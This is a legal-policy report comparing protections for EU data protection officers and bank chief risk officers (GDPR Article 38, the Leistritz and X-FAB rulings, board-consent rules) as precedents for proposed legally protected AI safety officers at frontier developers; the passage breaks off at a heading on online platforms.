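# Legally protected internal officers: data protection officers, bank chief risk officers and proposed AI safety officers

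## What a protected officer is, and what would count as success

Some laws require an organisation to appoint someone to monitor a risk that the organisation creates. In the European Union, a company whose core business involves tracking people on a large scale must have a data protection officer (DPO), who monitors how it handles personal data. Banks must have a head of risk management, usually called the chief risk officer (CRO), who works separately from the people who lend and trade. Because the organisation pays these officers, the same laws limit its freedom to remove them. A protected officer, in this sense, is an employee or contractor who holds a legally required oversight post and whose removal is restricted by law.

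Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, set up ethics and safety teams voluntarily and can close them at will. Some researchers, advocates and legislators therefore want the law to require a safety officer at these companies and to protect whoever holds the post. So far that officer exists only in proposals. The nearest thing to a trial of the idea is in privacy and banking, where the law already requires similar officers. The questions are whether those mandates preserved functions that companies dropped when they were voluntary, and whether those functions then changed anything.

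### The four parts of a protected post

A protected post has four parts, and laws combine them in different ways. The designation duty is the legal obligation to fill the post. Dismissal protection is the legal limit on removing the holder. Standing covers the officer's reporting line, budget, staff and access to information. Authority covers whether the officer may advise on a decision, escalate it to someone more senior, approve it or block it.

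American investment regulation requires both advisers and funds to designate a chief compliance officer, but it protects only the fund's officer from dismissal. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the two rules together in 2003. The rule for registered investment advisers, which are firms that manage other people's money, sets no limit on the officer's removal. Under the rule for investment funds, only the fund's board of directors can remove the officer. The SEC expected the fund's officer to be an employee of the adviser in many cases, so two people at the same firm can hold the same title with very different protection against removal.

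EU privacy law also protects DPOs whom a company appoints voluntarily, as Thomas Helbing's *Position of the Data Protection Officer* points out. The company may not dismiss them for doing their job. German law adds a stronger protection, but only for DPOs whose appointment is mandatory.

An officer can have standing without a statute. A company may let its CRO report straight to the board because the directors find that useful. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, considers such a reporting line sound practice whether the organisation wants it or a regulator requires it. But if management grants the reporting line by choice, it may remove it in the next reorganisation.

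Protection also does not guarantee authority. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, gives the DPO a direct line to top management and protection against dismissal, but the officer's tasks are to inform, advise and monitor, with no power to stop a project. By contrast, the SEC wants the compliance chief of an American investment adviser to have enough seniority to make colleagues follow the firm's policies, yet the firm remains free to replace that officer. The legal texts do not show which of the two has more influence from day to day.

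### Four forms of dismissal protection

Lawmakers have used four quite different devices to protect people who raise concerns at work.

The GDPR forbids an organisation to dismiss or penalise its DPO for performing the officer's tasks. It still allows the employer to do so for other reasons, such as cutting costs or closing a department. An officer who thinks the stated reason is a pretext has to contest it, and the outcome then depends on the employer's motive.

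A **just-cause rule** requires the employer to have a serious ground for every dismissal, so the motive matters much less than it does under a ban on particular reasons. Germany applies this rule to DPOs. In July 2018 the German company Leistritz gave notice to its DPO, who had held the post for less than six months, because it planned to outsource the work. The German courts that heard the case held the dismissal invalid because a restructuring is not a just cause. The country's Federal Labour Court would have had to decide for the company if the German rule had been incompatible with EU law. In *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union let Germany keep its stricter rule, so long as employers can still dismiss an officer who lacks the necessary professional qualities or fails to do the job properly. A conflict of interest can also be a sufficient ground. DLA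 Piper's *Dismissal of a company data protection officer* describes a ruling in which the Federal Labour Court found such a conflict where the DPO also chaired the works council, which represents employees. Some German legal scholars object on economic grounds that the rule presses a company to keep an officer for the long term once it has made the appointment.

A **board consent** rule changes who can remove an officer but doesn't limit the grounds for removal. In the United States, a fund's board can remove its compliance chief at any time, but executives can't do so without the board's consent. The European Union's *Prudential Supervision* provisions have a similar rule for a bank's head of risk management. The SEC justified its rule by citing fund managers that had let favoured investors continue rapid in-and-out trading that harmed the fund, even after their own compliance staff had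 warned them. Those staff had no clear route to the board. Board consent protects an officer against executives only as far as the board is willing to disagree with them, so the SEC's rule also requires the votes of a majority of the independent directors.

A stricter version requires an outside body to consent to the dismissal. The EU's own institutions and agencies appoint their DPOs for three to five years. They may dismiss a DPO early only if the DPO no longer meets the conditions for the job and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), their data protection regulator, agrees beforehand.

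**A claim for retaliation.** Whistleblower protection bans an employer from punishing a person who reports wrongdoing or danger. The person usually enforces the ban by suing afterwards, when the job may be gone and the disputed decision already carried out. Like the GDPR's ban on dismissing or penalising data protection officers for doing their job, it depends on the employer's motive. But whistleblower protection covers reports, while the GDPR's ban covers the officer's everyday work, including an unwelcome opinion on a new product that nobody would call a disclosure.

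The remedy for a wrongful dismissal matters as much as the form of the protection, because even a strict consent requirement can carry little penalty for ignoring it. German law treats the dismissal of a DPO without just cause as void. In 2025 the European Defence Agency, an EU body, asked the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) for consent to dismiss its DPO, missed the deadline for supplying further information, dismissed the officer anyway and appointed a successor for four years. *Decision 55/2025 of the European Data Protection Supervisor* (2025) found a breach and imposed a reprimand. The agency had apologised, but had also complained that it lacked practical guidance on the procedure. Binding rules on how to seek consent followed in January 2026 (EDPS, 2026).

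Some laws also guard against an employer keeping an officer in place but making the job miserable. The GDPR's ban also covers penalties short of dismissal. The SEC's fund rule requires the board to approve the compliance chief's pay and forbids the fund's managers from coercing or misleading the officer.

### Where the officer sits, and who does similar work

Many large companies manage risk using what auditors call the three-lines model. The first line is the business units, which are responsible for managing the risks that come with making and selling their products. The second line is specialists in, for example, risk, compliance and security, who support the business units, monitor them and challenge their judgement. The third line, internal audit, checks the work of the other two and answers to the board. A CRO belongs to the second line, and a DPO's mixture of advice and monitoring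 fits there too. The IIA, which maintains the model, describes second-line roles as "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because their advice and challenge form part of management's own decisions. Independence from management is a defining feature only of internal audit.

Dismissal protection can be read as an attempt to give second-line staff some of the auditor's independence while keeping them involved in the decisions they are supposed to influence. It does not address other weaknesses of the three lines model. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, collects several from earlier critics: specialists who work close to profit-seekers may come to share their appetite for risk, may lack the skill to challenge the business, and may not realise that they see only what the business units choose to show them. Spreading responsibility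 for a risk across many people may also leave nobody in charge of it.

Several other roles resemble the protected officer closely enough to cause confusion.

A named officer is a person whom a company must identify as responsible for compliance, which in itself gives the officer no special protection. A 2024 amendment to EU bank law, in the text from the Council of the European Union, requires banks to keep written statements of each senior manager's duties and show them to supervisors on request, so that it is clear whom to hold to account. A DPO is in nearly the reverse position. The EDPS's *Role of the Data Protection Officers in EU institutions* (2025) places legal responsibility for compliance on the institution, and the officer helps it comply. One person can be both named and protected, but a law that only names an officer increases that person's risk without making their position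 more secure.

Whistleblower law protects the act of reporting, by anyone on the staff, but doesn't provide a budget, a right to see documents or a seat at the meeting where managers discuss a plan. A protected officer, by contrast, should hear of the plan while it can still change. The two protections can overlap, since an officer whom everyone has ignored may decide to report the matter outside the organisation.

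The external auditor is more independent than either but usually knows less. When the SEC wrote its fund rule, it considered requiring compliance reviews by outside experts but decided against it, keeping the option open in case the new officers proved too weak. It also chose not to require that a fund's compliance chief work only for the fund. Funds typically have no employees of their own, so such a person would be "divorced from all fund operations" and would depend on information that had passed through the adviser's senior managers. Executives would also be unlikely to consult an outsider before making a decision. The SEC conceded that an officer on the adviser's payroll has a conflict of interest. Schuett takes a similar view of AI companies. External auditors may lack context, companies may not want to show them sensitive research, and an audit captures a single moment, so Schuett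 would use external auditors alongside internal audit rather than in place of it.

A voluntary team is an ethics or safety group that a company chose to create and can dissolve at will. It may have excellent staff, a large budget and even a veto over product launches, but only for as long as management wants. It is therefore the natural comparison for a legal mandate, because it shows what companies do with such a function when no law makes them keep it.

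### Three outcomes, and the evidence for each

A mandate might succeed in three senses: the post exists, the holder can dissent and keep the job, or the organisation's risk falls. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others, and much confusion comes from treating them as the same.

The easiest thing to check is whether the post exists. Organisations must give their DPO's contact details to the privacy regulator, so there are official records. For voluntary teams, the evidence comes from company announcements, departing staff and journalists. Existence is weak evidence of success for a mandated post, because the law requires it, and somewhat stronger evidence for a voluntary team, because management could have closed it. Checking the officer's time, staff and other duties is more informative, since a company can meet the letter of the requirement by appointing an overworked lawyer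 with an incompatible second job. Researchers call this symbolic compliance, which means adopting the form that a law requires without changing how decisions are made.

Whether an officer can dissent and keep the post is harder to observe. Surveys of officers, inspections by regulators, interviews, court cases over dismissals and inquiries into corporate failures all provide evidence, but each is incomplete. An officer who has never objected has never tested the protection. Surveys of current officers miss those who have left. Court files cover only the officers who chose to sue, and officers asked about their own independence have some reason to overstate it.

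Evidence that risk falls comes mainly from statistical studies that compare losses or risk-taking at banks with stronger and weaker risk functions. These comparisons are open to selection bias. A cautious bank may both appoint a powerful CRO and make safer loans, so the officer would look effective even without having had any effect. Studies that follow banks before and after a change in the law can partly deal with this. Inquiries into failed banks give far more detail about how managers treated a warning, but they don't cover cases where an officer prevented a failure.

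In discussing how to judge the three-lines model, Schuett separates reducing harm to an acceptable level from two more modest aims: making sure that managers and directors know the main risks, and that the company complies with the rules on risk. An officer could achieve both of the modest aims without reducing harm.

An officer's dissent may not reduce risk, since the officer can object and keep the job while the project goes ahead anyway. Risk may also fall without any recorded dissent, when engineers drop a plan they expect the officer to oppose. Interviews are more likely than statistics to detect this kind of influence, though they measure it poorly.

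Comparing mandated posts with voluntary teams is also difficult because a bank's risk function may persist mainly because supervisors can fine the bank or withdraw its licence, not because of the rule on dismissal. Nobody can randomly assign companies to have a protected officer, and, as Schuett notes of the three-lines model, two firms that report the same structure may run it differently. Schuett also doubts how well results from other industries would apply to AI companies, which focus on research and whose products create a wider range of risks.

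## What the law gives the data protection officer

Three articles of the GDPR cover the data protection officer. Article 37 determines which organisations must appoint one, Article 38 sets out the officer's position in the organisation, and Article 39 lists the officer's tasks. These articles apply directly in every EU member state. National legislators may add to them, and Germany has widened the duty to appoint an officer and strengthened the protection against dismissal. The two leading court cases, *Leistritz* and *X-FAB Dresden*, concern how the German rules fit with the GDPR.

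### Who must appoint an officer, and what the officer does

Every public authority must appoint a DPO, except courts when they are judging cases. A company must appoint one if its core activities require regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale, or consist of handling sensitive data on a large scale, such as health records or criminal convictions. The GDPR sets no minimum staff size or turnover. An online advertising network or a private hospital clearly needs a DPO, while a machine builder that holds personnel files and a customer list probably doesn't, however many people it employs.

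Article 37 also lets member states extend the duty. According to de lege data's *Bürokratieabbau per Hintertür* (2026), a post on a German privacy law blog, a company in Germany needs a DPO once 20 of its people constantly work with automated processing of personal data. Whatever its size, it also needs one if it does market research, passes on personal data as a business, or processes data in a way risky enough to require a formal impact assessment. Twenty office workers at computers can be enough, so the German rule covers many ordinary firms that the GDPR alone would not.

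The officer may be an employee or an outside contractor, and must have expert knowledge of data protection law. The core tasks are to advise the organisation and its staff on their duties, and to monitor whether they comply with the law and the organisation's own privacy policies. This includes monitoring how management assigns responsibilities, how it trains staff and what its audits cover. The officer is also the regulator's contact person. Before a project that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the organisation must write a data protection impact assessment and ask the officer for advice on it.

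Article 38 requires the organisation to involve the DPO in good time in every matter that concerns personal data. The organisation must also provide the necessary resources, access to the data and the processing operations, and the means to keep the officer's knowledge up to date. The article sets no minimum budget, staff or number of hours, so the organisation decides in the first instance what is necessary. Managers may not give the officer instructions on the DPO's tasks, for example by prescribing what an opinion should conclude or forbidding a call to the regulator.

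The data protection officer reports directly to "the highest management level". This guarantees that the officer can bypass the heads of the business units, but not necessarily that the officer can meet the non-executive directors. The officer also has a duty of secrecy about the work, which helps staff to confide in the officer. German law strengthens this secrecy with a right to refuse to testify. The duty also makes it harder for an officer whom management has ignored to go to the press.

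Managers must hear the DPO's advice but may reject it. In joint guidelines of 2017, the EU's privacy regulators recommended that a DPO who disagrees should be able to take the objection to top management, and that the organisation should record its reasons for rejecting the advice. The DPO can also turn to the regulator, which, unlike the DPO, can ban processing. The organisation remains legally responsible and pays any fines and damages, and it can't defend itself by saying it had appointed an expert.

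This arrangement makes sense because whoever decides should answer for the decision. But it leaves the DPO to rely on persuasion, backed by the possibility that the regulator might investigate. The ban on dismissal is therefore important, because an adviser who can't block anything and can lose the job for giving unwelcome advice would have little reason to give it.

### What Article 38(3) forbids

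An organisation may not dismiss or penalise its DPO "for performing his [or her] tasks". The GDPR does not define any of these words, so in *Leistritz* the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) gave them their everyday meaning. The court read the ban as covering any decision that ends the officer's duties, puts the officer at a disadvantage or amounts to a penalty. The ban protects outside contractors as well as employees. It is meant to preserve the officer's functional independence, meaning the freedom to carry out the tasks without pressure, and does not aim to regulate the whole employment relationship.

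Restructuring is the most obvious ground on which an employer can still remove the officer. Because Article 37 allows an outside contractor to hold the post, a company can close its internal privacy office, hire a service provider and still comply with its duty to appoint an officer. The reorganisation would look the same on paper if the company's motive were to get rid of an officer whose objections it had grown tired of.

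Poor performance is harder to separate from the protected work. A manager who dislikes strict advice will tend to see it as too legalistic, too slow or of no use to the business. A court then has to decide whether the officer did the job badly or gave sound advice that the manager disliked.

Article 38(3) also doesn't specify who has to prove the employer's motive or what remedy applies if the motive was the forbidden one. These two points largely decide such cases, and national law and courts settle both. The same provision can therefore keep an officer in the job in one country and bring modest compensation in another.

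### *Leistritz* and the German just-cause rule

Under section 6(4) of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, an employer may remove a DPO from the post only for just cause, and may end the DPO's employment only if the facts would justify termination without notice. This second restriction continues for one year after the officer leaves the post. The rules cover public bodies, and section 38(2) extends them to private companies only where appointing a DPO is mandatory.

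German law takes the just cause standard from section 626 of the Civil Code. Just cause exists only if, after weighing both sides' interests, the employer cannot reasonably be expected to continue the relationship even until the end of the normal notice period. The employer must also act within two weeks of learning the relevant facts. Typical grounds in a DPO's case are betraying secrets or persistently neglecting the duty to monitor.

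The officer in *Leistritz*, called LH in the court papers, joined the company as head of legal affairs on 15 January 2018 and became its DPO on 1 February. On 13 July the company gave LH notice of dismissal, effective 15 August. It planned to outsource both its in-house legal work and data protection.

LH won in the lower courts. The Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) then asked the CJEU whether Germany was allowed to go further than the GDPR. Most German scholars regarded section 6(4) as a rule of employment law, on which the EU had no power to legislate in this way, but a minority thought it conflicted with the GDPR.

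The CJEU took a position close to the majority view in June 2022. It held that, apart from the specific protection in Article 38(3), rules on ending an employee's contract belong to social policy, where the EU and its members share power and a member state may protect workers more strictly than EU law does. Germany could therefore require just cause even for a dismissal unrelated to the officer's tasks. But national protection must not undermine the aims of the GDPR, so employers must still be able to dismiss an officer who is unqualified or fails to do the job.

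Niemann and Wypych's *BAG follows ECJ ruling* reports that the Federal Labour Court decided for LH on 25 August 2022. Leistritz had described its need to restructure too generally to show that it couldn't reasonably keep LH on. The judges did not rule out restructuring as a ground altogether, and an employer might have just cause if it would otherwise have to pay a former DPO for years with no work to offer. According to the published headnotes of the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *2 AZR 225/20* (2022), the rule restricts an employer's constitutional freedom to run its business, but proportionately. An employer that has given only ordinary notice also can't make that notice valid later by showing that a just cause existed all along.

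*Leistritz* comes unusually close to a controlled comparison of two forms of protection, since on the same facts LH won with the German rule and would have lost without it. Nobody had to establish whether LH had annoyed anyone. But the rule also protects officers who never faced any pressure, and nothing in the judgments suggests that Leistritz was punishing LH for advice. The case took four years from the letter of notice to the final ruling.

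How an employer can dismiss an unsuitable officer in Germany remains partly unsettled. The Federal Labour Court reasoned that removing the officer from the post is usually enough to protect the GDPR's aims, so the employer needn't also end the employment. The regulator can also demand the removal. Niemann and Wypych, who advise employers, object that the court's reasoning somewhat evades the CJEU's condition, because the CJEU referred to terminating the contract, not just taking away the role. The distinction matters to officers because they can lose the post and still keep their salary.

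Companies can also plan around the rule. Niemann and Wypych advise those that want flexibility to appoint a DPO for a limited term or use an outside provider, either of which satisfies the duty to appoint. But an officer who hopes for a renewal has reason to stay on good terms with management, and the protection against dismissal doesn't help much when a contract expires.

In *2 AZR 223/19* (2019), decided under the previous version of the German act, the Bundesarbeitsgericht held that even a mandatory DPO loses the special protection once the workforce drops below the threshold at which the company must appoint one. The one-year protection for former officers begins at that moment.

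### *X-FAB Dresden* and conflicts of interest

A DPO may have other duties, as long as they don't create a conflict of interests. In *X-FAB Dresden*, the court had to decide when another job is incompatible with the post, and whether strong protection against dismissal could keep an officer with such a conflict in place.

The officer, FC, had worked for the company since 1993 and chaired its works council. X-FAB, its parent and the parent's other German subsidiaries each appointed FC as their DPO from June 2015, to achieve one standard of data protection across the group. In September 2017 the data protection commissioner of the state of Thuringia wrote to the parent company that the roles of DPO and works council chair might clash. The company defended the appointment, citing a 2011 Federal Labour Court ruling. In November the commissioner concluded that the group had had no valid DPO since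 2015, threatened to appoint one itself and mentioned a possible fine of up to €50,000. The companies removed FC on 1 December, and repeated the removal as a precaution on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply.

FC won in the first two courts. The Federal Labour Court then referred the case to the CJEU, which confirmed in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023) that a member state may require just cause for removing a DPO from the post as well as for ending the employment. The CJEU slightly widened the limit from *Leistritz*, holding that national protection also undermines the GDPR if it prevents an employer from removing an officer whose conflict of interests rules out independent work.

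The CJEU held that no second job is in principle incompatible with the post of data protection officer (DPO). A conflict of interest may exist where the other duties would have the DPO decide the objectives and methods of processing personal data, because the DPO must review those decisions independently. National courts must assess each case on its facts, including the organisation's structure and internal policies.

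Germany's Bundesarbeitsgericht applied the test on 6 June 2023 and found against FC (*9 AZR 383/19*). It reasoned that a works council decides for itself which employee data it needs from the employer and how to use them. The chair takes part in those decisions and also represents the council externally. As DPO, FC would therefore have had to monitor processing that FC helped to shape. The 2015 appointment had been valid, contrary to what the commissioner believed, but the conflict gave X-FAB just cause to revoke it. The court did not decide whether an ordinary member of a works council could be a DPO.

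The court decided the case under the older German act because the removal, in December 2017, came before the GDPR applied, but it said the same standard for conflicts of interest applied under both laws. It also said that an employee who serves as DPO will always have to check some of their own work, and that this alone does not create a conflict of interest. In a companion case decided the same day, *9 AZR 621/19* (2023), the Bundesarbeitsgericht confirmed that Germany's protection against removal from the post is compatible with EU law.

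Under this test, a person with real power over how a company uses data can't be its DPO, so lawmakers can't give the DPO authority simply by reserving the job for a senior executive. The officer's authority is limited partly because the officer must be independent. The same problem affects the design of protected posts in general, since an officer who regularly decided how projects should run would be reviewing their own decisions. A narrow power to delay or refuse a project might still be compatible with reviewing it.

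The two cases are weak evidence on whether protection lets an officer dissent, because neither judgment describes a DPO who lost the job for opposing a plan. Leistritz removed its DPO because it wanted to outsource a department, and X-FAB removed its DPO under pressure from a regulator.

### What three months' salary bought in Brussels

A Belgian ruling shows how the weaker European protection works without a just-cause rule. Claeys & Engels' *Compensation in case of dismissal of Data Protection Officer* describes a hospital that employed one person as both DPO and chief information security officer, the manager in charge of protecting its computer systems. After almost four years, the hospital dismissed the officer and paid 13 weeks' salary in place of notice.

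The hospital complained of poor communication. According to Ius Laboris' *Belgian court awards compensation for dismissal of Data Protection Officer* (2025), it found the officer too theoretical, too rigid and unable to turn recommendations into concrete plans. A manager might describe either a weak adviser or an inconvenient one in these terms. The officer claimed three months' salary for the breach of Article 38(3) and another 17 weeks' salary for a manifestly unreasonable dismissal.

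On 17 May 2024 the French-speaking labour court in Brussels required a hospital to prove that it had dismissed its data protection officer for reasons unrelated to that role. The hospital argued that its complaints concerned the officer's other role, in security. The argument failed because the two roles were intertwined and the complaints applied to both. The court awarded the officer three months' salary.

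The officer's other claim, that the dismissal was unreasonable, failed. In four years the officer had given only ten pieces of advice. The hospital's register of its data processing had not been updated since 2019, and the officer had neither maintained the register of data breaches properly nor told the hospital that it existed. The court thought any prudent employer would have considered dismissal. The same dismissal was therefore unlawful under the GDPR but reasonable under Belgian employment law. The burden of proof explains much of the difference. On the GDPR claim, the hospital had to prove that its motive was innocent and couldn't, while on the other claim the officer had to prove that the dismissal was unreasonable.

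This result should make supporters of protected posts a little uneasy, because the officer it protected seems, on the court's findings, to have done rather little. Making the employer bear the burden of proof will sometimes compensate such officers. But the protection would rarely help anyone if officers had to prove their case, because the employer holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

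Neither the GDPR nor Belgian law fixes the compensation for a dismissed DPO. A Belgian court awarded one officer three months' salary, but it couldn't award more than the officer had asked for. In *Three months' protection indemnity for a dismissed DPO* (2025), Altius considers it likely that a larger claim would have succeeded, because the judges referred to the higher sums that Belgian law grants to trade union representatives, victims of discrimination and others. Legislators may not follow that lead, as Altius also notes that the Belgian coalition government has agreed to reduce the number of dismissal protections.

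Still, the award gives an idea of how much protection the European ban offers on its own. The hospital already owed 13 weeks' salary for the missing notice, and the breach of Article 38(3) roughly doubled that amount. The officer did not return to the post. A large company could easily afford an extra three months' salary to get rid of a DPO who stood in the way of a profitable product. In Germany, the dismissal would have been void without just cause, and the employer would have had to keep the officer on. The European Defence Agency was reprimanded for replacing its DPO in 2025 without the required consent. The remedies in these cases vary far more than the wording of the protection.

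### Whether the mandate will last

A company can't abolish the DPO role where it is required by law, but a legislature can remove the requirement. Governments in Britain and Germany have both tried to reduce the duty to appoint a DPO, to relieve businesses of paperwork.

Britain kept the GDPR's rules in its own law after it left the EU. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner observes that *X-FAB* doesn't bind British courts but remains relevant there, because the British framework for DPOs is substantially the same. The Conservative government's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill would have replaced the DPO with a "senior responsible individual" from the organisation's senior management. Only public bodies and organisations engaged in risky processing would have needed one. This role would have been much closer to that of a named officer who answers for compliance than to that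 of an independent adviser. The bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which Parliament passed in 2025 under a Labour government, left the DPO in place.

The EU's efforts to simplify its rules have so far left the core of the mandate unchanged. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would amend several parts of the GDPR but not Articles 37 to 39. In July 2026 the leaders of Germany's governing parties went further and agreed to press the EU to exempt small and medium-sized companies from the GDPR altogether. Dachwitz (2026), in *Schwarz-Rot will 99 Prozent der deutschen Unternehmen vom Datenschutz ausnehmen*, a report for the news site netzpolitik.org, notes that 99.3% of German companies were in that category in 2023. Tobias Keber, the data protection commissioner of Baden-Württemberg, objected that the category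 includes both a craft workshop with a few harmless records and a small health company with vast amounts of sensitive data. Germany can't enact the exemption alone, and its cabinet did not include it in the key points for reforming data protection supervision that it adopted on 2 December 2026.

The German duty to appoint is less secure, because the national parliament can repeal it without the EU's agreement. It already covers fewer organisations than it did when LH lost the job in 2018, because the threshold has since risen from ten people to 20. On 4 December 2025 the chancellor and the heads of the state governments resolved to drop the national duty and rely on Article 37 of the GDPR. The interior ministry published a draft dated 27 November 2026 that would do so from 1 January 2028. According to de lege data, the change is in the fourth article of a bill about administrative procedure,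 and the ministry didn't mention it when announcing the bill.

The draft would also narrow the protection against dismissal. The just-cause rule now covers any DPO whose appointment is mandatory under German or EU law, but it would cover only those whose appointment EU law requires. de lege data found no transitional rule for officers already in post. A court might give them the one-year protection for former officers, by analogy with the 2019 ruling on shrinking workforces. Companies could still appoint a DPO voluntarily, but they would then have to comply with all of Articles 37 to 39, which may discourage some from doing so.

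The professional association of German DPOs, the BvD, argues that the repeal would save companies nothing. Its *Die Rolle der Datenschutzbeauftragten (DSB) stärken* (2025) lists the duties that would remain, from documentation to reporting breaches. The BvD expects managers to pay lawyers for advice that they now get from their DPO. It also predicts weaker security, because the DPO is often the only security expert in a medium-sized firm. The association has an obvious interest in its members' jobs and gives no figures to support these predictions. But it is correct that every substantive obligation would stay in force after the repeal. The blog de lege data makes the same point and expects some companies to discover this too late.

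Outside supervision is unlikely to fill the gap soon. Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Bundesregierung will Länder beim Datenschutz entmachten* that rising numbers of complaints leave German regulators hardly any time for inspections they initiate themselves. The cabinet wants to move most supervision of business from the 16 states to the federal commissioner. State commissioners estimate that the federal office would need to grow from 430 to about 900 posts, although a former federal commissioner put the need far lower. The cabinet's paper gives no staffing figure and makes the plan subject to funding.

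As of early December 2026, Articles 37 to 39 stand unchanged and the German threshold of 20 still applies. Parliament has not yet passed the ministry's draft, and a wider reform of the Federal Data Protection Act is due in 2027. If the draft becomes law, many of the officers it affects will be in LH's position. Leistritz had to appoint a DPO only under German law, as Thomas Helbing's note on the case, *CJEU, judgment of 22 June 2022, C-534/20, Leistritz*, records. From 2028 a company like it could leave the post empty, and an officer like LH could no longer rely on the just-cause rule. The BvD expects many smaller firms to stop appointing a DPO because of the cost. Their decisions would provide rare direct evidence of how much of the function survives once the law no longer requires it.

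## What the law gives bank chief risk officers and platform compliance heads

A data protection officer who loses the job for giving unwelcome advice can sue. A bank's chief risk officer depends for protection mostly on the board of directors, which may have to consent to the officer's removal, and on a banking supervisor that can act against the bank. The EU has since extended this arrangement to the compliance heads of very large online platforms.

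Many banks already had a CRO before the 2008 financial crisis, but at several that failed or needed rescue, the risk managers lacked the rank to restrain the people who brought in revenue. In November 2009, Britain's Walker Review of bank governance recommended that a bank should need its board's agreement to remove the CRO. Regulators also wanted to know whether better governance on paper changed anything in practice, so in November 2011 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, agreed to review banks' risk committees and CRO departments, and how supervisors judged their effectiveness.

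### American rules on the post and on removal

In 2010, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law. Section 165(h) requires large American bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks, to have a risk committee on the board. At least one member must have experience managing risk at large, complex firms. Congress did not require a CRO, but the Federal Reserve, which supervises these parent companies, added that requirement by regulation in 2014.

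The Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023), section 252.33 of its regulations, apply to holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets. Like the risk committee's expert, the CRO must have experience managing risk at large, complex financial firms. The CRO oversees the setting of company-wide risk limits, monitors whether business units comply, and must resolve weaknesses in risk management in good time. This last duty goes well beyond a DPO's duty to advise, and an officer can hardly fulfil it without some power over other managers.

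The CRO reports directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The committee must review the CRO's reports at least every quarter and keep full records of its proceedings, so a later inquiry should be able to find any warning the CRO gave it. Its chair must be an outside director who has not worked for the company in the previous three years. The company must set the CRO's pay in a way that is consistent with an objective assessment of risk. A bonus that rose with trading profits would presumably break this rule.

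Section 252.33 does not restrict removal of the CRO, so under this rule a chief executive may dismiss the CRO without asking the risk committee. It also sets no deadline for filling a vacancy, and Silicon Valley Bank had no CRO for about eight months in the year before it failed.

A different agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supplies the missing protection for the large, nationally chartered banks it supervises. Under its "heightened standards" (OCC, 2023), the board or its risk committee should approve every decision to appoint or remove a Chief Risk Executive, as well as the executive's annual pay. The term covers anyone who leads an independent risk unit and ranks one level below the chief executive, so a bank can have several. These executives should have unrestricted access to the board, and no executive from a business unit should oversee their work.

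The OCC also expects the risk unit to tell the board when its view of a material risk differs from the chief executive's, or when the chief executive is not following the bank's risk rules. This makes reporting a disagreement part of the job, so a chief executive will find it harder to treat the report as disloyalty. The GDPR does not place a similar duty on data protection officers.

But the heightened standards are guidelines, which use "should" where a regulation would use "must". The OCC can use them to order a bank to correct its arrangements, but they don't give a dismissed officer a legal claim. They also don't cover state-chartered banks, such as Silicon Valley Bank. American law therefore requires a CRO at the parent company under one rule, and protects risk executives at some of the banks under separate guidelines.

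### Board consent in Europe and the Basel principles

Article 76 of the EU's 2013 Capital Requirements Directive requires a bank to have a risk management function that is independent of its business units and has enough authority, resources and access to the board. The function must take part in drawing up the bank's risk strategy and in all material decisions on managing risk. Its head must be an independent senior manager with no other area of responsibility. A small bank may give the job to another senior person if this creates no conflict of interest.

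The bank may not remove the head of risk management without the prior approval of "the management body in its supervisory function". In Germany this means the supervisory board, which is separate from the executives. Where companies have a single board, it means the board in its role of overseeing management. The wording matters because a board on which executives cast most of the votes would offer little protection against them. The head of risk must also be able to go directly to the body in its supervisory function when necessary.

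Article 76 does not list acceptable reasons for removal or state whether a removal without approval is void. National law and the supervisor have to settle these questions.

The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the main financial centres, has no power to make law, but many countries adopt its standards. Its 2015 principles on corporate governance recommend that the board or its risk committee approve the appointment and dismissal of the CRO. Unlike Article 76, they also recommend that the bank disclose a CRO's removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. The principles discourage "dual hatting", where the finance chief or another senior manager also serves as CRO.

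The Central Bank of Bahrain, or CBB (2018), turned these recommendations into binding rules. A bank there must disclose a CRO's removal, whatever the reason, and explain it to the central bank. The board's remuneration committee must also approve the CRO's pay and budget. Control of the budget matters because a chief executive who can't remove a CRO may still be able to take away the CRO's staff.

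Disclosing a CRO's removal and discussing it with the supervisor helps protect the CRO even when the directors side with the chief executive, because an outsider can then ask why. A bank might avoid both steps by persuading the CRO to resign, since a negotiated departure with a generous settlement may not count as a removal.

### Britain's personal approval and liability

Britain first adopted the Walker Review's idea as guidance. The Rulebook of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the country's bank supervisor, preserves the text as it stood in April 2012. Under the guidance, a CRO should be accountable to the firm's governing body, which should approve the officer's pay and any removal. Day to day, the CRO should report to a very senior executive, normally the chief executive, the finance chief or another executive director. The EU directive, which applied to Britain at the time,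 later required the board's consent to remove a CRO.

Since March 2016 British banks have also been subject to the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives personally accountable for their part of the business. It covers the CRO, who is therefore accountable as well as protected. The regulators must approve a person as fit for the role before they can take it up permanently, and the bank must file a statement of their responsibilities.

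Regulatory approval protects the CRO indirectly. A chief executive who forces out a stubborn CRO can't freely choose a more obedient successor, because the regulators must approve that person too. The bank must also notify the regulators when an approved executive leaves.

The regime's penalties depend on the "duty of responsibility". If a bank breaks a regulatory requirement, the regulators can fine or ban the senior manager responsible for that area, but they must show that the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament had originally legislated to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but the government dropped that requirement before it took effect.

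A senior manager can also be imprisoned for up to seven years for taking or agreeing to a decision that causes the bank to fail, or for not taking steps they could have taken to prevent such a decision. The offence requires that the manager knew of the danger and behaved far below the standard that could reasonably be expected. A CRO who stayed silent in the meeting where the decision was made could in principle be guilty.

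### From banks to online platforms

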